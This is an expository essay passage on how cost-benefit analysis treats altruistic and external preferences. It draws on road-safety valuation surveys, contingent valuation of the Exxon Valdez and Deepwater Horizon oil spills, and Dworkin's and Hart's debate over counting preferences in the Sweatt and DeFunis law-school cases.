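If people care at all about others' safety, but not about others' money, they should be willing to pay more for a programme that protects everyone than for a device that gives the same protection only to them. Road safety surveys have tended to find the opposite. Brady reports that Arianne de Blaeij and colleagues reviewed 96 estimates in 2003 and found higher values for private than for public reductions in risk. He remarks that, taken literally, such figures would imply that people are misanthropes who benefit when others are in more danger.

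De Blaeij's group suspected that respondents were free riding, understating what a public programme is worth to them because they expect others to pay. Another explanation is that the questions described the two goods differently. In a Swedish survey by Lars Hultkrantz and colleagues, the private device would remove the user's risk of death or severe injury within the city of Örebro, while the public programme would prevent 16 deaths and severe injuries there in a year. The survey did not state how the programme would affect respondents' own risk, so some may have thought of it mainly as protection for other people. Brady argues that in that case analysts should add the two answers together. The goods can also differ in other ways, since road safety measures may bring lower speed limits and some people prefer private provision to public.

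A fourth explanation is that respondents care about what others have to pay. Suppose a pure altruist values his own safety at $100 and gives his neighbour's private utility half the weight of his own. He believes she values the same safety at only $40, and both must pay the same tax. The programme is worth 100 + 0.5 × 40, or $120, to him before tax. Each dollar of tax costs him $1.50 once he counts hers, so he will accept a tax of at most $80, compared with $100 if he considered only himself.

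Gyrd-Hansen, Kjær and Nielsen (2016), in *The value of mortality risk reductions*, tested this explanation on 1,200 Danes divided into six groups. Respondents learned that 4 in 100,000 Danes die in traffic each year. Each then made ten choices, every time choosing one of two ten-year safety initiatives or no initiative.

One group considered public measures such as better street lighting, financed by a tax. Their choices implied that a household would pay 969 kroner a year to lower the annual risk by 1 in 100,000. A second group faced the same choices after reading a one-sentence version of Johansson's proposal, that everyone else would pay exactly what the initiative was worth to them. Their choices implied 1,307 kroner, about 35 per cent more. A third group predicted which initiative most of 1,000 randomly chosen Danes would prefer, and their predictions implied 466 kroner.

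Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues conclude that people lower their answers to avoid forcing others to pay for something they suppose others value less. They think this supposition is mistaken, because the third group's predictions fell well below what respondents themselves would pay. But the mistake may be smaller than it looks, because that group predicted what a majority would choose. If a minority values safety very highly, the majority's choices can imply a lower value than the average.

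The answers also varied for reasons unrelated to what others would pay. The first group had read how many lives each initiative would save. Another group, restricted to people with access to a car, considered similar public measures without that information, and their figure was only 627 kroner. This difference is as large as the one produced by the sentence about payment. Car users asked about private safety equipment, also without a count of lives, gave 778 kroner, but the difference from 627 was not statistically significant.

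There is some laboratory support for the fourth explanation, which Messer, Poe and Schulze (2008) tested in *The Value of Private Risk Versus the Value of Public Risk*. Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues report that the participants with the most to gain from a risk-reducing policy offered significantly less for it than for an equal reduction in their private risk.

Outside road safety, people have sometimes valued public programmes more than private protection. Jorge Araña and Carmelo León surveyed 700 households about influenza, asking some about a vaccine for themselves, and others about a policy that would lower everyone's chance of infection by the same amount. According to Brady, they found that people would pay 14 to 24 per cent more for the public policy. To guard against the problems with the road surveys, they kept the questionnaires otherwise identical, had respondents think about their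 own risk in both, and specified that the policy would go ahead only if everybody agreed to pay.

An analyst needs to know which explanation is right, because each implies a different correction. Free riding makes the figure for the public programme too low. Concern about other people's bills is a genuine preference, but it also makes the figure too low if people underestimate how much others value safety.

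### Testing whether concern is about safety

A person whose only concern for others is their safety would give the same answer with or without Johansson's sentence, which changes only what others pay. The Danish answers rose when the sentence was included. Unless it affected respondents in some other way, for instance by making the tax seem fairer, at least some of them cared about other people's money, and the condition for counting altruism in full did not hold.

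Other evidence suggests that people care more about others' safety and health than about their money. Brady describes an experiment in which Fredric Jacobsson and colleagues let 360 students give either money or nicotine patches to a poor patient with diabetes. Ninety per cent gave patches, although the students knew that the patient would rather have the money. In the formula, their α was larger than their β.

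That does not show that β was zero, because the students chose between two gifts, and even someone who cares a good deal about the patient's money can care more about his health. The example may also favour paternalism, because many smokers wish they could stop, and a donor might think the patches serve the patient's own longer-term wishes. Brady also points out that less than 10 per cent of US aid to families in 2002 was cash, and most of the rest went on things like medical care and food. But voters and legislators can prefer aid in kind for other reasons, such as fear of fraud.

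For a national programme, the size of β is crucial. When n is large enough for (n − 1)α and (n − 1)β to be well above 1, k is close to α/β. It then depends almost entirely on how much more people care about strangers' safety than about strangers' money, and hardly at all on how much they care about strangers overall.

According to Brady, Jones-Lee estimated that allowing for altruism would raise the value of a statistical life by 10 to 40 per cent, far less than the Greensboro multiples might suggest. In the Greensboro illustration, (n − 1)α was about 4.8, so (n − 1)β would have to be about 3.1 for k to be 1.4, and about 4.3 for k to be 1.1. Jones-Lee's range therefore fits the Greensboro answers if people care about strangers' money between two-thirds and nine-tenths as much as they care about strangers' safety. The survey data cannot be used to confirm this, because they cover concern for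 other people's injuries but not for their spending.

### What official guidance does

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to analyse regulations in Circular A-4. The 2003 edition distinguishes general altruism, which is concern for other people's overall welfare, from selective altruism, which is concern for particular aspects of it. Agencies need not measure general altruism, because it should add equally to benefits and costs. If there is evidence of selective altruism, they should consider it in both. The first instruction matches Bergstrom's result for pure altruism, and the second amounts to asking for α and β separately.

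OMB replaced the 2003 edition of Circular A-4 in November 2023, but an executive order in January 2025 required it to reinstate the 2003 text. Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the draft of the 2023 edition, argues for a revision, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

Agencies that use values from wage studies get a figure that reflects only the value people place on their own safety. That figure is right only if people care about others' welfare as a whole or not at all. Brady wants agencies to raise it. He recalculated two Environmental Protection Agency analyses, including one of a rule on nitrogen oxide pollution that drifts between states, using Jones-Lee's increase of 10 to 40 per cent. He concludes that the adjustment can change whether a programme passes. His case depends on people caring specifically about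 others' safety, and the evidence for that is weaker than he suggests.

British practice draws on the same research. Jones-Lee developed the 1991 result under contract to the Department of Transport. In its appraisal guidance, the department now bases the human cost of a road death on willingness to pay, and describes that cost as covering the victim's own loss and the pain, grief and suffering of relatives and friends. It does not add a separate amount for what strangers would pay to keep one another safe.

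## The Exxon Valdez oil spill: valuing places and animals one will never see

The strangers whom a road safety programme protects have their own willingness to pay, so an analyst can count them whether or not anyone else cares about them. Seabirds have no willingness to pay, so when oil kills them, an analyst can collect dollar values only from people, many of whom will never visit the place. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, American lawyers and economists had to decide whether to count those values.

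On 24 March 1989 the Exxon Valdez left the shipping lanes in Prince William Sound to avoid icebergs, struck a reef and released 11 million gallons of crude oil. Fishing businesses could bring private claims for their losses, and economists could estimate the loss to anglers and campers. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, cites an estimate of only $4 million for lost recreation in the Sound, which leaves out the loss to people who cared about the Sound but did not go there.

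Banzhaf (2016), in *Constructing Markets*, traces the economic idea behind such concern to John Krutilla, who wrote in 1967 about the value of preserving a resource simply because it exists. Economists call this existence value, and US damages law generally uses the term passive use value. It leaves no trace in what people buy. Carson and Hanemann write a person's utility as

u = T[φ(x), q],

where x is everything the person buys and q is the condition of the Sound. The person chooses x but not q. Whatever q is, the best x is the one that makes φ(x) as large as possible, so a spill can lower the person's utility without changing a single purchase. Elena's concern for Dev was invisible in her shopping for the same reason. If the person also fishes in the Sound, q enters φ as well, and spending on fishing trips reveals that part of its value but not the rest. To learn the rest, economists have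 to ask.

### Voting on an escort fleet

In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled, in *Ohio v. U.S. Department of the Interior*, that passive use losses were compensable under the Clean Water Act and the Superfund law on hazardous waste. It also rejected federal rules that ranked surveys below every other method of measuring damage. The state of Alaska meanwhile commissioned a contingent valuation survey, in which respondents say what they would pay if a described choice were real. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe the 18 months of focus groups and pilot studies used to design it in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*.

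Interviewers visited a random sample of homes across the country, and three-quarters of eligible households took part. They spent almost half of each 40-minute interview explaining the spill and a plan to prevent another. They told respondents that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that it threatened no Alaskan bird species with extinction, and that the populations would probably recover within three to five years. To keep the estimate low, they showed photographs of living animals but none of oiled ones.

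Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years, by which time all tankers would need double hulls. The ships would help prevent accidents and contain any spill. Oil companies and households would each pay a one-time tax. Each respondent heard one price for their own household and was asked whether they would vote for the plan. At $10, 67 per cent said they would vote for it, and at $120, 34 per cent did.

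Carson and colleagues used these votes and a follow-up question at a higher or lower price to estimate that the median household would pay about $30. They multiplied this by the number of English-speaking households to get a total of $2.8 billion.

The median was a cautious choice, but the cost-benefit test uses the sum of what households would pay, which requires the mean. If three households would pay $5, $30 and $160, the sum is $195, while three times the median is only $90. The mean was harder to estimate because nearly 9 per cent of respondents would pay more than $250 and were not asked how much more. If each household would pay only the lowest amount consistent with its votes, the mean is about $54 and the total is $4.87 billion. A curve fitted to the same votes gives a total of $7.19 billion.

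The votes also reflected things other than the value of the Sound. About 18 per cent of respondents volunteered that Exxon or the oil companies should pay, and they were much less willing than others to pay, though some of them may have cared a great deal about the Sound. Adjusting for their protest raises the median from $30 to $37. On the other hand, a third of respondents thought that they were likely to visit Alaska some day, so part of the total may be the value of a future holiday. Another organisation got almost identical results when it put the same questionnaire to a national sample two years later.

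Exxon settled before trial, so no court ruled on the survey, although Carson says Exxon had seen the results. The company paid $1 billion for damage to natural resources, on top of more than $2 billion it had spent on response and restoration. The Coast Guard later introduced a programme much like the one in the questionnaire, and an escort ship soon pushed away a tanker that had come within about 100 feet of the rocks.

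The largest later exercise of this kind followed the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, which released about 134 million gallons into the Gulf of Mexico. In 2013 and 2014, researchers working for the government trustees of the Gulf's natural resources interviewed 3,656 adults. They told respondents that another spill would happen within 15 years and asked them to vote on a programme that would prevent its damage, at a one-time tax of between $15 and $435. The average household would pay at least $153. Across some 113 million households, that comes to the $17.2 billion reported in *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion* (Kiderra 2017). The figure includes the value of visiting the Gulf as well as passive use. BP's 2016 settlement set aside about half as much, $8.8 billion, for natural resources.

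### Milgrom and Hanemann on sympathy

Exxon paid for research on contingent valuation and presented it at a conference in Washington in March 1992. Carson and Hanemann, who had both worked on the Alaska survey, write that the main criticisms were that answers hardly changed with the amount of wildlife at stake, that they depended heavily on how the interviewer put the question, and that including passive use value was double counting. In response, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration convened a panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. The panel concluded that passive use losses belong in damages and that good surveys are reliable enough to be a starting point for courts.

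Alan Randall, writing in the policy journal Choices (1993), called the argument for excluding passive use "entirely pragmatic" because it rested on doubts about measurement. That is true of most of the objections, but double counting would be a mistake even if surveys measured everything perfectly.

The economist Paul Milgrom took up the double-counting charge in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993), published in the volume from Exxon's conference. According to Bergstrom, Milgrom argued that benefits should be measured by the sum of private valuations, as in the private-value test. Someone who sympathises with a victim is responding to a loss that the victim's own valuation already includes.

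Suppose a spill would cost a fishing village $1 million, and a million people elsewhere would each pay $2 out of sympathy to spare the villagers that loss. Preventing the spill would cost $1.5 million. Prevention fails a cost-benefit test if only the villagers' loss counts, but passes if the sympathisers' $2 million is added. Yet if the sympathisers each sent the village $1.50 and let the spill happen, the villagers would be $500,000 better off than with prevention, at the same cost to everyone else. People who care about the villagers' welfare as the villagers judge it should therefore prefer to send the money.

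The argument is even stronger in a lawsuit. Once the polluter has paid the villagers $1 million, they are as well off as before the spill. Sympathisers who are pure altruists then have no remaining loss for a further $2 million to compensate.

Michael Hanemann, a defender of altruistic valuations, disputed Milgrom's conclusion. His best-known example, from *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation* (1994), concerns Catholics who bought fish on Fridays because the Church forbade meat. Economists who estimated the demand for fish included these buyers even though they acted from duty. Economists normally take preferences as they find them, and it would be odd to examine motives only when valuing wildlife.

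The example answers the objection that duty or sympathy cannot be the basis of a real preference. It doesn't answer Milgrom's charge of double counting, because nobody else's valuation includes the benefit of a Catholic's Friday fish. If a parishioner bought fish for a neighbour, and an analyst added both people's willingness to pay for the neighbour to have it, the question of double counting would arise whatever the parishioner's motive. So the dispute depends less on why people care than on whom or what they care about, and on whether that person or thing is already counted.

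Concern for other people can be a source of existence value. A woman who never leaves Ohio may want the Sound kept clean so that Alaskans can enjoy it. Kenneth McConnell asked in a 1997 paper whether altruism undermines existence value, and the answer depends on the kind of altruism. If her altruism is pure, the Alaskans' own valuations are enough to decide whether the clean-up is worth its cost. If it is paternalistic, meaning she wants them to have clean water in particular, her valuation adds something theirs leave out.

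### Beings outside the count

Milgrom's argument applies only if the total includes the valuations of those the respondent sympathizes with. It includes the villagers' valuations but not the birds'. Murres, the seabirds that made up three-quarters of the carcasses found after the Exxon Valdez spill, have no willingness to pay, cannot file claims and cannot accept money in exchange for their lives. When a respondent in Ohio votes for the escort ships for the sake of murres, nothing else in the total represents what the birds lose.

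In the formula for effective weights, 1 + Σ a_ij, the 1 is the person's own entry in the sum. A bird has no such entry, so its weight is only Σ a_ij. If the analyst removes other-regarding preferences, the person's weight falls to 1 and the bird's to zero.

Excluding people's concern for others restores equal treatment among people, but for an animal it removes the only way its welfare could affect the decision. Suppose each of 1,000 households would pay $8 to protect a seal colony, purely for the seals' sake. With that concern included, protection is worth up to $8,000. Without it, protection counts as worth nothing, and the project fails a cost-benefit test even if it costs a dollar.

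Foreigners are in the same position when an agency counts only benefits to its own country's residents. If oil from an American spill drifts onto a foreign coast, such an analysis counts the losses there only if Americans care about them. The remedy can differ, though, because an agency could collect foreigners' own valuations.

Carson and Hanemann discuss bequest value, which is what people would pay to keep a place for their children and grandchildren. In their model, descendants' well-being, like the condition of the Sound, affects a person's utility but is outside that person's control. An analyst who counts both bequest value and the forecast value of trips to the Sound in 2080 counts part of the same benefit twice. But if the analysis covers only people now alive, it counts benefits to visitors in 2080 only through bequest value.

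Counting other-regarding preferences is still a poor substitute for counting animals' own welfare, because it makes an animal's weight depend on its popularity. If dolphins have a million admirers and deep-water snails have none, the snails' weight is zero however many a spill kills. An animal that people dislike would have a negative weight.

### Counting nature directly

An alternative is to count animals' well-being directly in social welfare. Johansson-Stenman (2006), in *Cost Benefit Rules when Nature Counts*, drops the usual assumption that only human well-being matters in itself and allows for several kinds of non-selfish preference. He finds that Samuelson's condition for public goods still holds, in terms of people's total willingness to pay, in several of the cases he analyses, even though animals cannot pay for what benefits them.

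For example, suppose each of the 1,000 households gets $3 worth of pleasure from watching the seals, and the town's planner judges that protecting the colony is worth $5,000 to the seals themselves. The full benefit is then $8,000. Suppose also that every household agrees with the planner about the seals, gives everyone else's money and pleasure the same weight as its own, and votes on an equal tax for all. Each will accept a tax of up to $8, because at that point the town's total payment equals the total benefit. These amounts add up to $8,000, which is correct. An analyst who then added $5,000 for the seals would get $13,000 and could approve a project that costs far more than it is worth.

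If the households had thought only of their own pleasure, they would have accepted no more than $3 each, and the analyst would have been right to add the $5,000. If they had given the seals half the weight that the planner does, they would have accepted $5.50, and the right addition would have been $2,500. So once nature counts directly, people's concern for it can cause double counting after all. The right addition depends on how much weight respondents gave the seals' interest, and on the size of that interest, which cannot be found by surveying humans.

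### Whooping cranes and fair shares

In surveys of existence value, it is often unclear what respondents have in mind. Bergstrom discusses a typical question described by the economist Don Coursey: what is the most a household would pay for a programme to increase the number of whooping cranes by 10 per cent? One respondent might take this to mean, "What would I give if the extra cranes depended on my contribution alone?", and another, "What is the largest tax increase I would accept for myself and people like me?"

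Suppose 101 people would each pay $20 for the cranes for their own benefit, and each gives every other person's private utility a weight of 0.01. If the cranes depended on one person's contribution, that person would give $20 plus 1 per cent of the $20 benefit to each of the other 100, or $40 in all. If everyone had to pay the same tax, that person would accept a tax of only $20, just as Alice offered only $100 once she took Bob's rent into account. Adding up the $40 answers gives $4,040, twice the true benefit of $2,020.

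The extra $20 comes entirely from concern for other crane lovers. Someone who cared about cranes but not about other people would say $20 in both cases. Milgrom's objection is sound here because the other crane lovers are themselves counted. Bergstrom thinks cost-benefit analysis should use the answer about a tax, and he suggests that surveys make clear which question respondents are answering. Both oil spill surveys did so by having respondents vote on a tax. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann give similar advice for different reasons. They conclude that analysts should use the method to evaluate realistic policy packages, not to extract abstract values for priceless goods.

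Voluntary donations are harder to interpret. Thomas Stevens and colleagues asked people what they would contribute to a fund for bald eagles, Atlantic salmon, wild turkeys or coyotes. Stevens, Thomas More and Ronald Glass later asked the same people for their reasons. According to Bergstrom, about 40 per cent said they wanted to do their "fair share" to help preserve wildlife. Others spoke of the pleasure of knowing that the animals would continue to exist, or of having contributed to a good cause.

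Analysts can learn little about benefits from respondents who state their fair share of the cost. Suppose a respondent believes that saving the salmon will cost $1 million and that 100,000 people will contribute. The fair share is $10, whether the salmon are worth $2 or $200 to that person. If everyone answers this way, the total is $1 million, the same as the cost people believed, so comparing the two can't show whether the benefits exceed the cost.

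Economists call the pleasure of having contributed "warm glow", a concept James Andreoni introduced to explain giving. Bishop (2018) notes that economists still disagree about how to define it and whether valuations based on it belong in economic value. Counting it is not double counting, because only the giver feels it. But it comes from giving, not from the salmon. The respondent might get as much of it from a donation to a hospital, and a compulsory tax might produce none. An analyst who counts it as part of the salmon's value overstates what would be lost if they disappeared.

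Some critics have argued that warm glow makes contingent valuation invalid. If respondents are paying for the feeling of having helped, their answers should hardly depend on how much good the programme does. The Deepwater Horizon researchers tested this by giving half of their sample a longer list of injuries. The shorter list covered oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips, and the longer one added dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. At every tax level, a larger share of people voted for the programme when they saw the longer list. Support was 58 per cent against 52 per cent at $15, and 28 per cent against 24 per cent at $435. The lower bound on average willingness to pay rose from $136 to $153.

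Warm glow alone would not produce that difference. But $17 is a small increase for so many more animals, and the first $136 could include a good deal of warm glow that did not depend on what was on the list. People who have already paid to protect marshes and birds may also have less left to spend on snails.

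## A segregated law school: preferences about who should get what

If animals count only through the people who care about them, a dolphin gets more weight than a snail. Ronald Dworkin argued that the same thing happens to people when a government adds up everything its citizens want. Someone whom others admire gets more weight than someone they despise, even if both want the same thing equally strongly. He used the argument to explain what was wrong with a law school that admitted only white students.

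### Sweatt and DeFunis

Dworkin set out the argument in The New York Review of Books in February 1976 and again the next year in *Taking Rights Seriously*. The 1976 essay compares two rejected applicants. In the 1940s the University of Texas Law School turned away a black applicant named Sweatt because state law reserved the school for whites. In the early 1970s the University of Washington's law school turned away a Jewish applicant named DeFunis, whose test scores and grades would have got him in if he had been black, Filipino, Chicano or American Indian. Both cases reached the Supreme Court, where Sweatt won. The Court never ruled on DeFunis's claim, because a lower court had already ordered the school to admit him and the school had agreed to let him graduate.

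Dworkin thought that Texas had wronged Sweatt but that Washington had not wronged DeFunis. Many lawyers disagreed, thinking that the two claims must both succeed or both fail because both schools sorted applicants by race. Dworkin argued that a law school owes its applicants treatment as equals, which means the same concern and respect as anyone else, but not equal treatment, which would mean an equal share of the places. If a parent has two children with the same disease, one dying and the other merely uncomfortable, tossing a coin for the last dose of medicine would give them equal treatment but would not show them equal concern. Likewise, a school must take an applicant's loss seriously, but it may still reject him if the community gains more than he loses.

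This defeats DeFunis's claim if Washington was right that more black lawyers would benefit the community. But Texas could make the same argument. Dworkin imagined an admissions committee in postwar Texas whose members had no prejudices of their own. They might judge that the state's firms needed more white lawyers than the school could train and would lose their business if they hired black ones. They might also expect alumni to give much less if the school admitted a black student. If the gains outweighed the loss to black applicants, Texas would seem to have as good a defence as Washington.

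### Personal and external preferences

Dworkin's answer depends on which preferences go into the sum. He contrasted external preferences with personal preferences, which are a person's preferences for their own enjoyment of goods or opportunities. A white applicant may favour segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference. He may also favour it because he despises black people and disapproves of the races mixing, which is an external preference.

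Dworkin thought that much of utilitarianism's appeal comes from its apparent impartiality. If a town can afford a swimming pool or a theatre but not both, the choice depends on how many people want each one and how strongly, and nobody's wish counts for more because the neighbours think well of them. External preferences undermine this impartiality. Suppose some citizens who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin called counting their preference "a form of double counting", because each swimmer benefits from both their own wish and that of someone who is pleased to see them swim. If other citizens oppose the theatre because they think it immoral, actors and audiences lose out because of what other people think of them.

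Suppose a law school has one place left, worth 10 to X and 12 to Y. If only personal preferences count, Y gets it. But thirty townspeople, none of whom will ever study law, each give X's good a weight of 0.1. Their concern adds 30 × 0.1 × 10, or 30, to X's total, which becomes 40, so X gets the place. X's good now has an effective weight of 4, while Y's still has a weight of 1. Three townspeople would have been enough to change the result, since they would have raised X's total to 13.

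Unlike the analyst of the street lamp, the townspeople have not forgotten a cost. Suppose the school charged a fee worth 4 units to whoever took the place, leaving X with a gain of 6 and Y with a gain of 8. The townspeople would care about X's fee as well as X's place, so the totals would be 24 for X and 8 for Y. Rescaling each townsperson's weights to add up to 1 could deprive Dev of his place on the music course, but here it would only lower X's total for the free place from 40 to about 37.

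The thirty may be X's old neighbours and teachers, who wish Y no harm. But Y still loses the place, just as Y would if they had no feelings about X and gave Y's good a weight of −0.1. In that case Y's total would be 12 − 36, or −24, and X would win with 10. Contempt for Y would also make the sum higher with the place left empty than with the place given to Y.

Y can lose even if the townspeople like both applicants. If they give X a weight of 0.1 and Y a weight of 0.05, X wins by 40 to 30. Chang describes a white man with preferences like these, who is pleased when black people succeed and more pleased when white people do. If the townspeople gave both applicants a weight of 0.1, Y would win by 48 to 40. Goodwill changes the ranking only when people feel more of it for one applicant than the other.

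For this reason, Dworkin thought it as unfair for a law school to count a fondness for men it considered "virtuous" as to count a prejudice against professional women. He had no such objection to choosing applicants for their intelligence. That policy also depends on what other people want, but wanting lawyers who win their cases is a personal preference.

### Counting everyone once

The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart attacked the argument in his 1979 essay *Between Utility and Rights*, reprinted in Nino's *Rights* (1992). According to Hart, real double counting would mean giving a Brahmin two votes and an Untouchable one. In the swimming pool case, the swimmer and the neighbour who supports the pool each have one preference, and each preference counts once. Hart thought that leaving out the neighbour's preference would be "undercounting", and presumably just as bad. Baker made a similar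 charge of "half counting". Chang reports that Baker thought Dworkin's rule favours people who have only personal preferences.

Both sides want to count everyone once, but they disagree about what to count. If the town adds up overall utilities, each person's preferences get the same weight, but X's life gets four times the weight of Y's. If it adds up private utilities, X's life and Y's get the same weight, but part of what the thirty townspeople want is left out. When some people attract more concern than others, no sum can give equal weight to both everyone's preferences and everyone's lives. The slogan that everyone should count for one, which Hart and Dworkin both quote, therefore cannot settle the dispute.

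Hart's next example was Parliament's decision in 1967 to end the blanket ban on sex between men in England. He thought the goodwill of liberal heterosexuals might well have decided the outcome. If it did, the defeated opponents could hardly complain that the procedure had treated them unequally.

Suppose that out of 100 people, 5 want this freedom for themselves, 50 others want them to have it and 45 do not. The reform passes by 55 to 45, and Hart is right that the losers have no grievance about the counting. But if ten of the 50 changed their minds, the reform would fail by 55 to 45. If only personal preferences counted, the vote would be 5 to 0 in either case. So Dworkin's rule protects the five from changes in what the other 95 think of them, while Hart's procedure does not.

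Hart's criticism is stronger where the external preferences are hostile. In that case, nobody's preference gets extra support from someone else's, so the charge of double counting doesn't apply. Hart thought Dworkin must therefore be objecting to the contempt such preferences express, but that is an objection to their content and does not apply to external preferences in general. A majority that denies someone a freedom also need not think the person inferior. It may only be telling the minority, "You and your supporters are too few", and a minority can win more support. Hart conceded that prejudice can turn a majority into a bloc that gives a despised minority no fair chance to argue its case. Segregated Texas was much closer to that than to an open contest of opinions.

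Hart also proposed a way to tell whether a wrong is about equality. If the Brahmin loses his second vote, the wrong to the Untouchable disappears. If a tyrant who has banned one religion bans all the others too, the wrong gets worse. Hart concluded that banning someone's religion is wrong mainly because it takes away a freedom, not because it treats people unequally.

By that test, Sweatt's complaint was about equality. Dworkin held that a state need not have a law school. If Texas had closed its school, it would have denied a legal education to white and black applicants alike, and Sweatt would have had no complaint of discrimination. Dworkin's argument fits the law school better than it fits the freedoms of religion, speech and sexual relations to which he later extended it.

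### Rival theories in the sum

In *A Matter of Principle* (1985), Dworkin said the phrase about double counting was "meant to summarize the argument, not to make it". He supported the argument with a new example, which Chang discusses at length. Suppose a community includes a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied and Jews fewer, simply because of who they are. A utilitarian official can be neutral between swimmers and theatregoers, but not between the Nazi's preference and utilitarianism, because both are theories about how much different people's preferences should count. If utilitarianism is right to weigh everyone's preferences equally, the Nazi theory is wrong. Dworkin therefore thought a utilitarian official should try to defeat the Nazi's preference, not help to fulfil it.

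Chang objects that this argument excludes too much. John Rawls's theory of justice is egalitarian, but it also contradicts utilitarianism. A utilitarian who followed Dworkin's reasoning would have to ignore citizens' preferences for a Rawlsian distribution of income as well as preferences for a Nazi one.

He also denies that counting such preferences is a strict contradiction. A utilitarian can believe that a rival theory is false, argue against it in public, and still think there is a duty to satisfy the preferences of people who believe it. The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, for example, reject fairness as a principle for judging laws but would count people's "tastes for fairness" like any other tastes.

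Chang's own objection is that this makes the planner partly a political pollster, who asks what people believe instead of working out what is right. If enough people hold a view, the planner has to sacrifice other people's interests to it, even if the planner considers it baseless.

Dworkin had already separated the truth of a view from its popularity in a July 1976 reply to readers' letters in The New York Review of Books. One reader pointed out that welfare programmes depend on external preferences too, since many people who support them will never receive the money. Dworkin answered that there is nothing wrong with having external preferences, and that nobody could be a liberal without them. An official may defend a welfare programme by arguing that it is fair, but may not justify it by saying that most people think it fair. If the programme is just, it is equally just in a country where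 the majority opposes it, although it is less likely to become law there. Dworkin's planner can therefore consider citizens' moral views as arguments but may not add them up as preferences, and so has to judge which arguments are sound.

The argument about rival theories also excludes too few preferences. The thirty townspeople have no political theory. They are fond of X, which contradicts utilitarianism no more than a taste for music does. Chang would exclude such preferences for a different reason. He thinks that if utilitarianism aims to give equal weight to everyone's equal interests, an observer committed to that aim would ignore any interest based on unequal concern for others.

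Not everyone agrees that this is the aim. Harsanyi defended utilitarianism as what self-interested people would choose behind his veil of ignorance. Someone choosing this way might turn out to be one of the townspeople, and would want X's success to count as part of their satisfaction. The philosopher Eric Rakowski has therefore suggested that utilitarianism abandons the idea that motivates it if it excludes external preferences. Chang replies that this assumes the veil of ignorance is the right test for a moral theory. He would replace it with the observer who has equal concern for everybody. The two sides therefore disagree about why anyone should add up preferences at all.

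Baker's compromise, which excludes only external preferences that deny people's equal worth, avoids part of this dispute. It would exclude the Nazi's preference and keep the Rawlsian's. But as the legal theorist Larry Alexander points out, someone can think it immoral for women to do certain jobs without believing that women are worth less than men. Baker's rule would seem to count that person's preference against a woman who applied for such a job.

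### Mixed motives

If a white student prefers white classmates, this seems to be a personal preference, since it concerns the company he keeps. Dworkin called it "parasitic" on external preferences, because it often comes from racist political convictions or contempt for black people. He thought officials should disregard it, since counting it would have the same effect as counting the contempt directly.

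Dworkin rejected the imaginary committee's arguments for the same reason. Texas firms would lose business by hiring black lawyers, and the school would lose gifts, only because the firms' clients and the school's alumni were prejudiced. A committee that relied on these facts would be basing its decision on prejudice, even though its aim was the prosperity of the state. He therefore held that a utilitarian argument for putting a despised race at a disadvantage is unfair unless the same disadvantage would have been justified without the prejudice. Where prejudice is widespread, he thought nobody could show this.

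Some of Washington's arguments also relied on external preferences, such as some black clients' preference for lawyers of their own race. But Dworkin thought that others, such as the benefit to classroom discussion, might be sufficient without such preferences. Washington could also argue that a more equal society is more just whatever its citizens want, an argument Texas could not make for segregation.

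The rule allows some policies whose effects are worse because of prejudice. Dworkin imagined a government that lets unemployment rise to hold down inflation. Prejudiced employers will fire black workers first, so black people will suffer most of the harm. But the government's case for the policy would be just as strong without that prejudice, which if anything counts against the policy.

Dworkin's definition is also unclear because, as Chang points out, he never specifies what counts as a "good". If the pleasure of seeing X admitted is a good, then the townspeople's preference for X is a preference for their own enjoyment, which makes it personal. Any external preference could become personal in this way. Chang suggests that Dworkin must have had a narrower definition in mind, perhaps one that covers only a person's own sensory or physical experiences.

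### The ascetic, the singer and the recycler

Dworkin applied his rule even to people who want less for themselves. An ascetic might live simply so that others can have more. Dworkin thought this preference also depended on external ones, and that a utilitarian argument might have to leave it out.

Chang gives the example of an environmentalist who spends an hour recycling. She gives up leisure worth 5 to her but gets satisfaction worth 8 from acting on her convictions. Leaving aside any benefit to others, a planner who counts everything sees a gain of 3, while one who ignores satisfactions that come from moral beliefs sees a loss of 5. The second planner would think it an improvement to stop her recycling, even by force, if the effort of stopping her reduced welfare by less than 5.

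Kaplow and Shavell give a similar example of two opera singers. One performs for the money. The other would not perform for the money alone, but does so because she also enjoys pleasing the audience. They say that under Dworkin's rule, the second singer should not be permitted to perform. Chang presumes that Dworkin would not want such policies, but thinks that Dworkin's idea of social welfare would in theory justify them.

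Chang repairs the rule by asking whose life a preference is about. Moral, political and altruistic motives count when people choose how to live their own lives, but not as reasons for deciding how other people should live or what they should get. He takes the principle from John Stuart Mill, who held that society may use power against a person's will only to prevent harm to others, and never just for the person's own good. Under this rule, the ascetic may go without, the environmentalist's 8 is counted, and the singer may sing. The townspeople may coach X for the entrance exam, and their pleasure in doing so counts, but their fondness for X does not strengthen X's claim to the place.

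The rule is harder to apply when one person's choice about their own life limits what others can do. Chang discusses people who have moral reasons for not wanting to encounter pornography. He thinks their preference can justify restrictions on displaying it in public, provided that it concerns the kind of sexual experience they want for themselves and not how others should live. A white student could similarly say that he has no views on how black people should live and merely wants white classmates. Dworkin excludes this preference because it stems from contempt. Chang, however, says that preferences about one's own life need not be excluded just because they come from moral or political views. To exclude the student's preference, Chang would have to object to its content, as Baker does, and argue that it denies black students equal respect.

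### Filters and rights

Utilitarians face an embarrassment if feeding a starving person and indulging the same person's sadism produce equal utility. Many critics respond by giving people rights that protect them from the sadist. In *Laundering preferences*, the political theorist Robert Goodin (1995) argues that theorists should first try to clean the preferences before counting them, using rules he calls "input filters". He thinks they hesitate only because they treat a person's preferences as a bare ranking of outcomes and ignore whatever lies behind it.

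Chang justifies filtering with Goodin's argument that choosing to make social decisions by adding up preferences itself limits which preferences can count. Chang accepts that the result is no longer utilitarianism in the usual sense, since it considers the source of satisfaction as well as the amount. It can also conflict with what everyone prefers.

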